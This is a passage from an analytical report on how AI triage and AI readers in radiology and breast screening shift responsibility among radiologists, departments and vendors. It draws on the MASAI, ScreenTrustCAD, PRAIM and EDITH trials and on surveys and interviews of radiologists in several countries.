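The main surveys and interviews have asked radiologists little about responsibility for the order in which scans are read. The European surveys asked about "AI-system output", which few respondents would have taken to mean a scan's place in a queue. The Glasgow radiologists interviewed about liability by Steel and colleagues discussed overruling the software, but not who would be responsible if it delayed a scan. It would be especially useful to ask people who use brain-bleed alerts, because an hour's delay could do their patients the most harm. NHS England is paying for 12 hospital networks to introduce AI for chest imaging, but the plan for evaluating that programme, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, describes the evidence on staff experience as limited.

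Radiologists can feel bad about delays they did not cause. One in Glasgow recalled that "my heart would have sunk" on finding a suspicious chest X-ray that had already waited a couple of weeks. That X-ray was in the ordinary backlog, before AI triage was introduced. The interviewees thought that triage had since left fewer such cases there.

Wilkie, the Grampian radiologist, said that AI "can't manage risk or take responsibility for patients", so checks would always be needed. A check can correct a wrong label, but it can't undo the delay the label has already caused. Kyeremeh and colleagues come closer to this problem by noting that setting priorities gives the tool "an independent function", though they hold the radiologist responsible for decisions about what an X-ray shows. In their 2022 survey of 175 people attending for chest X-rays in Aberdeen, about 70% approved of AI prioritising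 images, but only 5% wanted it to report them alone.

Unless the department adds reading time, triage makes patients whose cancers the software misses wait longer, as the example of Patient B shows. But some patients may have approved of triage because they thought it could only help. One in Glasgow reasoned that a missed cancer would leave the patient no worse off than before.

The radiologist who read B's scan at 9:40 had the least to do with his delay. She followed the order her department gave her, and checking the unflagged scans for missed bleeds would have defeated the purpose of the list. She would bear more responsibility if she had ignored a reason to open his scan sooner, such as a phone call from the emergency doctor.

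The vendor should be responsible for whether the software performs as described and for any advice the vendor gave on the threshold. One missed bleed would not prove that the software is defective. US rules forbid triage software from removing a scan from the queue, but that protects B only if someone reads his scan in time.

Most of the responsibility belongs to the department, because it decided how many false flags to accept, how many radiologists to put on the shift and whether to use triage at all. In Grampian, two radiologists helped set the threshold, so radiologists can be responsible for a delay through their part in running the service even if they never see the patient's scan. Their choice may still have been reasonable, because flagging more X-rays would have caught more cancers but also lengthened the urgent queue. They would owe a patient with a missed cancer an explanation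 of why they set the threshold where they did. To get compensation, B would probably have to show that the extra thirty minutes made his injury worse.

A department can also limit how long any scan waits. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated a Hamburg hospital's chest X-ray list. Triage cut the average time to a report for a collapsed lung from 80 minutes to 36, but the longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178 because the AI sometimes missed the collapse and sent the X-ray to the back of the list. When they added a rule that moved any X-ray to the front after a maximum wait, the longest time fell to 979 minutes and the average rose by three minutes.

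## Screening trials in which AI replaces one of two human readers

A triage threshold affects how soon a radiologist reads a scan and, in breast screening, can also affect how many radiologists read it. Three large studies tested this second use of a threshold, or something close to it, in working screening programmes between 2021 and 2023: MASAI in southern Sweden, ScreenTrustCAD in Stockholm and PRAIM in Germany. In all three, radiologists found at least as many cancers with AI as without it. But the AI had a different role in each study, and MASAI was the only one in which radiologists read mammograms knowing that no colleague was due to read them too.

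### How the AI score set the number of readers in MASAI

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score in their worklist before opening the images.

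For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. The instructions were to turn these marks on only after reading the images without them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's 2023 safety analysis, give results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Radiologists | AI marks | Share of women | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
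|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 76% | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 16% | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 7% | 72.3 |

The software failed to score the remaining 1%, who had ordinary double reading.

Only radiologists could decide to recall a woman. A radiologist reading alone could disregard any AI score or mark, and could clear the woman, recall her or refer her to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided. The score threshold determined whether a woman automatically got a second opinion. If the 58-year-old's faint white specks had scored 9, one radiologist could have looked at them, seen the AI's mark and cleared her without any colleague knowing.

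Lång and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the recall decision to humans. Doing so limits false alarms, and it is a practical way to meet existing medicolegal requirements while the legal position of AI working alone is unclear.

The trial's designers also wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on mammograms they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on those they knew were high-risk. This makes it harder to assign blame when a radiologist misses a cancer in a mammogram with a score of 2, because she may have been less suspicious, as the designers intended.

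### What happened to cancers and interval cancers

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the double-reading group, an increase of 29%. They recalled 2.1% of women with AI and 1.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They recalled almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer (772 with AI and 765 without), and did 44% fewer readings with AI.

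A more important test was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. If single reading led radiologists to miss more cancers, interval cancers should have become more common. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial's preset limit was a 20% increase. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI group stayed within that limit, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

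Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed either at screening or between screenings, compared with 73.8% for double reading. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

In earlier studies, the same software gave about 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. If that was also true in MASAI, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group followed a mammogram that scored lower and was assigned to one reader, or roughly one for every 1,100 single readings. On this rough estimate, a radiologist who did 5,000 single readings a year could expect four or five of those women to be diagnosed with an interval cancer. With double reading, the number would have been nearly nine per 5,000 readings,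 but a colleague would also have cleared each of those women.

Most of these cancers would not count as negligent misses, because in earlier reviews only 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. A radiologist may still feel responsible for the rest, particularly when her name is the only one on the result.

### Whether MASAI's radiologists deferred to the score

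Radiologists in MASAI often disagreed with the AI's strongest warnings. The software labelled about 1% of mammograms "extra high risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 39% of these 655 women and cleared the other 400 or so.

That is good evidence that the radiologists did not obey the AI blindly. They may still have followed the instruction, because the AI may have marked many scars or harmless calcifications that any specialist would recognise. In the safety analysis, 72% of the extra-high-risk women they recalled had cancer, which suggests that they chose well, but nobody biopsied the women they cleared, so this does not show that they were right each time.

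Two radiologists also read every mammogram that the AI rated extra-high-risk, so neither had to dismiss the AI's highest risk rating alone. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is normal in that region. This meant the first reader shared the decision, but it made the second opinion less independent.

Lång and colleagues had worried that single reading would cause "reader anxiety" and lead radiologists to send more cases to consensus meetings, where a lone reader who feared the consequences of a mistake could share the decision. In the full trial, radiologists referred 3.8% of mammograms in the AI group and 3.7% in the double-reading group, so there was no sign of a general move to share responsibility.

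This evidence is indirect. Radiologists may have become more confident about low-scoring mammograms and more anxious about those scoring 8 or 9, and the two effects may have cancelled out. The trial allowed only readers with more than two years' experience to read alone, and 15 of the 16 radiologists qualified. A service with less experienced staff might see more referrals.

### AI as an independent reader in ScreenTrustCAD

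In ScreenTrustCAD, AI had a role closer to that of a human colleague. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, studied 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system made by Lunit each read the mammograms without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a woman's mammograms as abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case with access to all the AI's information and decided whether to recall her.

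Because all three readers judged almost every mammogram, Dembrower and colleagues could calculate the results of different combinations of readers. One radiologist plus AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Pairing a radiologist with AI would have sent 21% more mammograms to consensus, but the panels dismissed enough of these that recalls would have fallen by 4%.

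The AI's threshold determined which mammograms it counted as abnormal. The researchers had used old images to set it so that AI plus one radiologist would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, but in the trial AI plus one radiologist found 4% more. The researchers concluded that a hospital might need to recalibrate the threshold after introducing the AI. Whoever recalibrates it would also be deciding how many cases the panels have to discuss.

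In ScreenTrustCAD, a radiologist who called a mammogram normal could not clear the woman if the AI flagged it. The AI's flag forced a panel discussion, as a colleague's would, and the panel could overrule the AI, the radiologist or both. No single reader in ScreenTrustCAD could recall a woman without anyone else's agreement, whereas a radiologist in MASAI could.

Two radiologists read almost every woman's images in the study; the second reading was missing for only 0.2% of mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* correctly classes it as a study of AI added to two human readers. The results are good evidence about the accuracy of that combination. But because the radiologists knew that a colleague would read the same images, the results don't show whether a radiologist would become more cautious or more careless if AI were the only other reader.

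Dembrower and colleagues also calculated the results for AI as the sole initial reader. They noted that this arrangement would leave many mammograms unseen by any qualified physician and raise questions about medical responsibility.

### How panels treated mammograms that only AI had flagged

The panels in ScreenTrustCAD did not treat AI flags and radiologists' flags equally, although both had the same formal effect. The AI alone flagged 1,898 mammograms, a figure obtained by subtracting the totals for two radiologists from the totals for all three readers. The same method gives 1,030 flagged only by the second radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives figures from a later analysis of the same trial for mammograms with two flags.

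| Who flagged the mammogram | Number | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,898 | 5% | 22% |
| Second radiologist only | 1,030 | 16% | 5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 39% | 25% |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57% | 2.5% |

In each of the top two rows, only one of the three readers had found the mammogram abnormal. The panels were three times as likely to recall the woman when that reader was a radiologist as when it was the AI. However, women recalled on the AI's flag alone were about four times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on one radiologist's flag alone. This suggests that panels required stronger signs of cancer before acting on an AI flag.

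Dembrower and colleagues think the panels were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew two colleagues had already found nothing suspicious. Other explanations are possible. A radiologist may flag a mammogram because the woman has reported a lump, which would justify a recall even if the image looked normal. The AI may also have produced many flags that were easy to dismiss and a few convincing ones. In that case, a low recall rate and a high cancer rate among recalled women could both reflect good judgement.

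That explanation fits the two groups of women with two flags less well. Panels recalled 360 women whom two radiologists but not the AI had flagged, and about nine had cancer. They recalled 244 whom one radiologist and the AI had flagged, and about 61 had cancer. The panels seem to have treated agreement between two radiologists as stronger evidence than agreement between a radiologist and the AI, although at this hospital it was much weaker.

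The panels could not have known that at the time, but a panel that has since seen these figures would find it harder to justify dismissing a flag mainly because it came from AI. The figures do not show how many dismissed flags were correct, because 1,811 of the 1,898 women flagged only by the AI were not recalled for further tests. Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow up interval cancers, including those that a reader had flagged and a panel had dismissed.

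The panels might also behave differently if AI actually replaced a reader. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, they would know that one radiologist had found it normal, instead of two, and might take the flag more seriously. The study's investigators argue that it may therefore have underestimated how many cancers AI would help to find. But if panels accepted more flags, they would also recall more healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the original trial had raised concerns about radiologists agreeing too much with wrong AI flags and too little with correct ones.

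### The safety net in PRAIM

The German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, so AI replaced neither reader. Each radiologist could choose, one mammogram at a time, whether to use software made by Vara, where some of the researchers worked. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two readers had used the software.

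The software tagged about 57% of mammograms as "normal" in the worklist before the radiologist opened them. It also classed about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but alerted a radiologist using the software only if she called one of these mammograms normal. This "safety net" alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider, and she could accept or reject it by herself. One radiologist in Germany could therefore dismiss an AI flag that would have needed two to dismiss it in Stockholm, unless the other reader had also found the mammogram suspicious.

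The alert appeared for 2,233 mammograms, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077, or 48%. Consensus conferences recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most of them, but the other radiologist may have flagged some.

The German radiologists changed their minds much more readily than the Stockholm panels acted on AI-only flags. This does not mean that they trust AI more, because the German threshold for an alert was stricter, which made the alerts more likely to be right. At least 9% of the alerts shown were for cancers, compared with at least 1% of the AI-only flags in Stockholm. As in Stockholm, nobody knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

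Radiologists also overruled the "normal" tag. In the AI group, 8,032 mammograms with that tag went to consensus, leading to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Without a human reader, those 20 women would have received a normal result. But having radiologists check the AI also meant recalling nearly 1,900 women who were not found to have cancer.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Normal mammograms are easier to read, so the difference does not prove that the tag made radiologists less careful. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may exploit automation bias by making radiologists less likely to recall women unnecessarily when their mammograms are tagged normal.

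After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The adjustment was needed because some radiologists read the mammograms tagged normal in Vara's software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Vara's software lacked a useful zoom function at first, and switching made it easier to share notes with colleagues who weren't using it.

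The radiologists' preference was understandable, but it meant that they often used AI for the women least likely to have cancer. The AI analysed every mammogram in the study and classed 3,140 in the comparison group as highly suspicious. The radiologists reading those never received an alert, because they had chosen other software. Many presumably noticed the suspicious findings anyway. When they didn't, whether the mammogram got a second check depended on the radiologist's choice of software, which had little to do with the patient.

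### What each arrangement means for 10,000 women

The following table scales each study's results to 10,000 women. An initial reading is one radiologist's first look at a mammogram, before any consensus discussion. The last column counts women whose mammogram only one radiologist ever judged.

| Arrangement | Initial readings | Consensus cases | Recalls | Cancers found | Judged by one radiologist |
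|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, two radiologists | 20,000 | 370 | 194 | 50 | 0 |
| MASAI, one or two depending on AI score | 10,790 | 381 | 209 | 64 | 8,830–9,210 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists | 20,000 | 738 | 293 | 45 | 0 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI | 10,000 | 895 | 280 | 47 | 9,105 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists plus AI | 20,000 | 1,080 | 309 | 48 | 0 |
| PRAIM, two radiologists | 20,000 | 1,111 | 383 | 57 | 0 |
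| PRAIM, two radiologists with optional AI | 20,000 | 1,127 | 374 | 67 | 0 |

The last column gives a range for MASAI because Hernström and colleagues do not divide the consensus cases by AI score. The lower figure assumes that all of these cases came from a single reader, and the higher figure assumes that none of them did.

Both ways of saving readings leave about nine in ten women with the judgement of one radiologist, but the radiologist's position differs. With one radiologist plus AI, as modelled in ScreenTrustCAD, all 9,105 sole decisions are normal results with which the AI agreed. If the radiologist missed something, the AI missed it too, though the AI cannot be held accountable. In MASAI, a radiologist reading alone could clear a woman whose mammogram the AI had scored 9 and marked as suspicious. If that woman later developed cancer, the record would show that the radiologist alone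 had overruled the AI.

The comparison also shows that recall rates depend heavily on local practice. German radiologists without AI recalled about twice as many women as Swedish radiologists in MASAI, a far bigger difference than AI made in any of the studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, found that recalls fell by about 20% with AI in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It concludes that the effect seems to depend on the threshold and how readers settle disagreements, not on the algorithm. It also describes the reduction in readings as something the operator sets. A screening service that picks a threshold to halve its workload is therefore also choosing how many women will rely on one person's judgement, and should be able to justify that choice.

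### What the trials left out, and the British EDITH trial

None of the three research teams reported measuring how responsible the radiologists felt. The trials recorded whom the radiologists recalled, how often they asked for a consensus meeting and, in Germany, how long they took, but not the reasons for their decisions.

A much larger trial, EDITH, should provide British evidence on reading behaviour. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), its entry in a public trial registry, plans for 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The trial will randomly assign each clinic day to one of three arrangements:

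- Two human readers, as now.
- One human reader followed by AI, which takes the place of the second reader.
- AI first, with one human reader for mammograms it scores as low-risk and two for those it scores as high-risk. The human readers can see the AI's result.

If the readers disagree about a recall, the case goes to arbitration. In the AI-first arrangement, a very high AI score sends the mammogram to arbitration whatever the human readers think. That gives AI more power than it had in MASAI, where the two radiologists who read an extra-high-risk mammogram could clear it without a meeting.

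According to the registry entry, at least one human will read every mammogram and at least two will make "final decisions about cancer detection". The second condition presumably covers only recalls and disputed cases, since a woman with a low AI score and a normal human reading would have had only one human reader. The UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* stated the aim more plainly, saying the technology enables one specialist to do what now takes two.

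BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that EDITH would begin testing five AI platforms in April 2025, but the ISRCTN registry gives 1 May 2026 as the date of first enrolment. The trial's registry status has changed from "not yet recruiting" to "recruiting", but nobody has edited the entry since November 2025, so the change may have been automatic and does not confirm that any women have enrolled. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, and the final analysis will wait for more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening.

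The main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The investigators will also examine how readers' performance varies with the AI product, its threshold, the time spent reading and the reader's experience. They plan to interview women about why they opt out and to study what helps or hinders introducing AI. The registered outcomes do not include whether readers feel more responsible when the second reader is a machine.

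## How breast radiologists in Sweden and elsewhere describe their changed role

In late 2021, while the two Swedish trials were under way, researchers at Lund University sent a questionnaire to the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging, to which most Swedish breast radiologists belong (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023, *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*). The researchers asked whom they would hold responsible for a reading that involved AI, which the trials did not measure. Forty-seven (45%) answered, a small number but a much larger share of the profession than the 2% who answered the European surveys.

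Most of the 47 radiologists had more than ten years' experience in breast imaging, and 18 read over 10,000 screening mammograms a year. But nearly half had never used AI in breast imaging, and only ten described their experience with it as large or somewhat large.

### Whom the Swedish radiologists held responsible

Respondents rated how responsible each of several parties would be for an assessment when AI is used alongside radiologists and when it reads alone. They could hold several parties responsible at once. Of the 47 respondents, 31 (65.9%) considered the radiologist responsible to a high or somewhat high degree when AI assists, but only six (12.8%) did when AI reads alone, perhaps with the radiologist overseeing it.

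The same people answered both questions, so at least 25 of them must have held the radiologist responsible in the first case but not in the second. A change in who replied could explain the small shift between the two European surveys, but not this one. Most respondents seem to have thought that radiologists are responsible for an image because they have read it. The four radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich who named the developer reasoned in a similar way. The Swedish respondents also gave healthcare providers and AI developers more responsibility when AI reads alone, so they were shifting responsibility to others, not just removing it from radiologists.

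Respondents outside the 12.8% could also answer "uncertain" or choose a low degree of responsibility, so the figure does not necessarily mean they all thought the radiologist would bear none. Respondents were judging radiologists in general, in a situation that was still hypothetical, so their answers do not show how a radiologist would feel if software missed a cancer in the programme she runs.

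Only two of the 47 respondents preferred AI as a stand-alone reader. Högberg and colleagues infer that physicians are unwilling to give up responsibility for medical decisions. That may be right, but some respondents simply thought the software wasn't good enough yet.

Twenty-one respondents chose the most popular arrangement, in which AI replaces one of the two human readers. This arrangement probably belongs with the 65.9%, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram. But the question covered any use of AI alongside one or more radiologists, so the answers cannot show whether a radiologist would feel more responsible without a colleague reading the same images.

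More respondents held the AI system responsible when it reads alone (48.9%) than when it assists (38.3%), a difference of five people. Software can't explain a missed cancer to a patient or compensate her, so these respondents may have meant only that the AI would have caused the error. One respondent distinguished responsibility from accountability, commenting that healthcare should "probably" take responsibility but that the AI system and its developer ought to be accountable for the result.

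Högberg and colleagues thought their respondents assigned radiologists somewhat more responsibility than earlier studies had found, citing the first European survey. The comparison is weak because that survey allowed only one answer.

### Extra findings and emotionally hard work

Many of the Swedish comments were about how the working day would change. One radiologist, apparently describing experience with AI, found it annoying to keep going back to harmless findings that would normally have needed no thought. This "disrupted the work pace, leading to more exhaustion". Another expected AI to mark changes that any radiologist would recognise as benign, but that would then take time to investigate and prove harmless.

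One respondent raised the case of a doctor who dismisses an AI finding that later turns out to be cancer, and thought radiologists would be in that position "all the time" because AI detects so much. Dismissals were indeed frequent in ScreenTrustCAD, where panels dismissed an AI-only flag for about one screened woman in 30. Few of those women are likely to have had cancer, but the radiologists could not know which. Apart from any legal risk, dismissing a flag may weigh on a radiologist more than never having noticed the spot, because she remembers deciding to dismiss it.

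Other respondents hoped AI would relieve their fatigue. One liked the idea of a second reader that "never loses concentration". Of the 45 who answered a question about workload, 33 at least sometimes struggled to find time for screen-reading, and those who struggled most tended to be more positive about AI. Overall, 38 of the 47 respondents were positive or somewhat positive. *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (Goh, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar hope in Singapore, where most radiologists welcomed help with routine reading and tiredness but did not want AI to replace their judgement, especially in complex cases.

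If AI takes over the routine reading, the remaining work could be the part of the job that breast radiologists find most draining. Besides reading images, they run clinics where they scan and biopsy worried women, and some Swedish respondents valued screen-reading as a break from that. One thought that working whole days in the clinic "would be hard".

The respondents disagreed about how AI would affect their professional role. Twenty expected no difference, 15 thought AI would strengthen the role, and 12 thought AI would weaken it.

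### What British, Norwegian and Serbian readers expected

In May 2020, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues asked British screening readers about four ways of using AI (*AI in breast screening mammography*, 2022). The 87 participants, 77% of them consultant radiologists, made up about a tenth of the country's readers.

| Name in the survey | What would happen | Readers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Partial replacement | One specialist and AI examine each mammogram, and a different specialist decides if they disagree | Approved, and preferred to the other three |
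| Companion | Specialists examine every mammogram as now and can consult AI | Divided |
| Triage | AI clears mammograms that are very likely normal, and a specialist reviews the rest | Divided |
| Total replacement | AI makes every decision without specialists | Objected |

Although the companion arrangement keeps the most human control, the readers liked it less than giving up one of the two human readers. A likely reason is that a companion gives them more to check without reducing how much they have to read. One reader who favoured AI mentioned staff shortages.

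In the survey, "triage" meant something closer to autonomous reporting. This means British readers were divided over whether AI should clear women by itself, although they objected to it making every decision. They may have worried less about AI clearing healthy women than about it deciding which suspicious mammograms to act on. Some may also have thought "triage" meant that AI would only sort the queue.

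De Vries and colleagues did not ask who would be responsible for errors, but some comments touched on it. One reader wanted national guidelines partly for "medicolegal protection". Another predicted that AI would increase recalls and that radiologists would be "left to cope with the fall out at assessment clinics". A third feared that readers would have too much faith in AI.

*Norwegian radiologists' expectations of artificial intelligence in mammographic screening*, like the British survey, mostly recorded the views of people who had yet to use the technology. Of the national programme's 98 breast radiologists, 60 responded, and 82% of those had little or no experience with AI in healthcare. Norwegian breast radiologists most often named a lack of trust in the system as a possible challenge, according to *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and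 Lång, 2024), a second paper on the Swedish survey. Of the Swedish respondents, 25 of 47 said they would trust AI's assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. Högberg, Larsson and Lång point out that it remains unclear what kind of critical checking doctors should do when they use AI. Until that is clearer, it is hard to judge whether this level of trust is appropriate.

Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, held two focus groups in July 2024, one with nine specialist radiologists and one with seven residents. One specialist said, "I wouldn't sign the AI results. I would always listen to myself," but would still run the AI on a mammogram that looked benign, to see whether it agreed. Unless the radiologist is prepared to look again when the AI disagrees, that second opinion offers only reassurance and can't protect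 the patient.

The Serbian radiologists hardly discussed responsibility. A couple said AI could not replace radiologists because somebody would have to answer for the software's errors. This is weak evidence that they were unconcerned, because the discussion guide covered benefits, barriers, emotional reactions and professional identity but had no section on responsibility. Jovanović and colleagues contrast their findings with an Australian survey in which most radiologists would not feel comfortable taking responsibility for the use of AI in triage.

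AI's value to a radiologist depended partly on how many colleagues she already had. Serbia's programme calls for two independent readers, but one participant from a small town said that her hospital had too few radiologists and used only one, who usually read at night and often on Sundays. AI could give her a second opinion. A programme coordinator who worked with five other radiologists said that a colleague's help meant more to her than AI's. Replacing a reader with AI in her hospital would take away some of that help.

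### Stockholm, during the trial and after it

Published accounts from radiologists who have used AI in working programmes come mainly from Stockholm and the area around Copenhagen. For *Humans think outside the pixels*, Engström and Viberg Johansson (2024) interviewed seven breast radiologists at Capio Sankt Göran during the hospital's ScreenTrustCAD trial. The radiologists had worked with AI for a year by then, according to *New study on radiologists' experiences of using AI to detect breast cancer* (Klingvall and Fernow, 2024).

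The seven radiologists were generally positive about AI and did not feel that it undermined their profession. It sometimes gave unclear or wrong results that made more work, as the Swedish survey respondents had feared, but the radiologists felt comfortable dealing with these. They preferred AI as a complement to human readers rather than as an independent reader. They saw it as a safety net and a way to confirm their decisions, but not as a way to correct errors or discover anything new.

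The trial's results do not quite fit that description, because about 19 of the cancers were on mammograms that only the AI had flagged. But those cancers were spread across a whole department over more than a year, among some 1,800 other AI-only flags that the panels dismissed. A radiologist could easily go months without seeing the AI find a cancer she had missed, but would see an apparent false alarm every week. She could describe her own experience honestly and still understate what the tool contributed.

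When the seven gave their interviews, two radiologists were still reading each mammogram. The hospital replaced one of the two readers with AI in June 2023. Karin Dembrower, who heads the department and led the trial, told a conference that radiologists had worked evenings and weekends to clear the backlog before the change. Afterwards, she said, the queues and the out-of-hours reading ended, and the department could spend more time on women with a diagnosis (Nicholls, *One AI, one radiologist*).

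Her account contradicts one of the main fears in the surveys, that AI would lead clinics to recall too many healthy women. The hospital's recall rate fell by 26%, while the number of cancers it found rose by about 12%. Some radiologists may still have had more of the emotionally difficult work that the Swedish respondents worried about, because supporting a woman who has just learned that she has cancer demands more of a doctor than reading a mammogram.

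Dembrower said some colleagues had been sceptical at first, but that the department now had "another tool to help us make the best decisions". Asked who is responsible, she said "the radiologist is the lead and the decision maker". As head of the department, she is a good source on how the service assigns decisions but a weaker one on how her colleagues feel about them, particularly as she helped to introduce the system. The seven interviews took place too early to show whether radiologists who called AI a complement still saw it that way once it had replaced a colleague.

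### Checking the AI in Copenhagen

The screening programme for Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, has used AI since November 2021. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), a presentation by the programme's head, describes how it works. If the software gives a mammogram a low risk score, the AI counts as the first reader and one experienced radiologist as the second. Two radiologists independently read all other mammograms with the AI's help. Disagreements go to a consensus list, and a radiologist always makes the decision.

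The anthropologist Perle Møhl spent five months watching radiologists in this programme get used to the software. The University of Helsinki's *When AI meets radiologists* describes what she saw. A few radiologists said they ignored the AI's marks, and Møhl saw them skip the last screen, where the marks were clearest. Others, including some of the most experienced, found the marks distracting. They spent time working out what the AI consistently missed or got wrong, and compared their own skill with the AI's.

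Radiologists who skip the AI's marks avoid being swayed by them but lose whatever help they offer. Studying every mark takes time, which the radiologists told Møhl was what they had least of. The programme's managers could not tell from a log showing that the AI had run whether a radiologist had studied the marks or skipped them. Staff in other kinds of radiology had to work out similar habits for themselves. *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices* describes radiologists and radiographers at two Danish hospitals developing a new kind of expertise by learning when to trust, question or override AI.

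The complaint about time is compatible with the programme's reported 33.5% reduction in radiologists' reading workload, which measures the number of readings rather than the time they take. AI replaced one of two readers for 66.9% of mammograms, and the reduction is half that figure. It leaves out any extra time radiologists spend on the AI's marks, so they could be doing a third fewer readings and still find that many of the remaining ones take longer.

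Recalls can matter more than reading time. Vejborg estimates that assessing one recalled woman takes as long as 30 to 50 single readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculates that a rise in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% would take up more time than replacing one reader saves. In the Capital Region, the recall rate fell from 3.09% in the year before AI to 2.46% in the first 13 months with it. But the rate had been 2.5% in the previous screening round, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

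The radiologists' complaints about distraction are therefore compatible with a lighter workload overall. They also support the expectation of the Swedish respondent who found AI tiring, but Møhl observed the radiologists early on, while they were still adjusting, and some of the distraction may have faded since.

### Reading without a second colleague

From November 2021 to the end of 2022, the Capital Region's AI classed 53,438 mammograms as low-risk. The programme recalled 215 of the women screened, and 14 had cancer. In all 14 cases, the abnormality was new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram. The AI analysed only the current images, while the radiologist could compare them with earlier ones.

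These 14 women benefited because a radiologist did not simply accept the AI's low score. But they represent only one cancer in about 3,800 low-risk mammograms, so a radiologist who read 10,000 of them in a year would find two or three. It must be hard to read each one as though it might show cancer. A colleague will look at the images only if the first radiologist suspects something.

*Do we know enough about AI in breast cancer screening?* reports Kristensen's interviews with radiologists and chief physicians in other Danish regions, where hospitals were preparing to introduce AI. They were optimistic that it would save time and improve quality, but worried about their workflow and about who would be responsible. Kristensen describes their role as shifting from decision-maker to quality controller and supervisor of the technology, a job for which they had neither training nor general guidelines.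 She asks who is responsible if the AI and the radiologist both make a mistake, and suggests that one person could bear a burden that two used to share.

Most respondents to the Swedish survey held the radiologist responsible when AI assists, which partly answers her question. The radiologists may still be right to object to the job description, since learning to read mammograms does not teach them to supervise software. A programme that expects them to do this as well should train them for it.

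The radiologists Møhl met talked about their work in ways that the term "quality controller" does not capture. Hanne, a semi-retired radiologist with more than 25 years' experience, said that when she examined a recalled woman, often weeks after the screening, she could still vividly remember the suspicious area on the mammogram. She attributed this to a constant sense of responsibility for the women's health. *The expert eye*, based on 12 weeks of fieldwork in a breast radiology department, similarly found that radiologists felt a strong ethical obligation when women came back for further tests.

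Hanne felt responsible to a particular woman whom she might later meet. She was not talking about who would be liable or about supervising an algorithm. Møhl argues that AI cannot replicate this feeling and asks what will happen to it as AI comes between radiologists and patients. Hanne evidently kept it in a programme that already used AI, though she had developed it over decades of reading mammograms without AI. The mammograms she described were ones on which she had found something suspicious. A radiologist is much less likely to remember, or ever meet, a woman whose mammogram both she and the AI considered normal.

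Some clinicians may be more comfortable delegating to AI than Kristensen's interviews suggest. Another Danish study, *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* (Jensen and Bjerring, 2026), found that people working in breast screening saw autonomous AI as ethically acceptable, while the theoretical literature regarded it as unethical. This seems to conflict with the Swedish survey, in which almost nobody wanted AI to read alone. Working with AI may have changed the Danish participants' minds, or they may have been thinking of autonomy in a looser sense, such as the Capital Region's use of AI as first reader with a radiologist still looking at every image.

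### Losing sight of normal breasts

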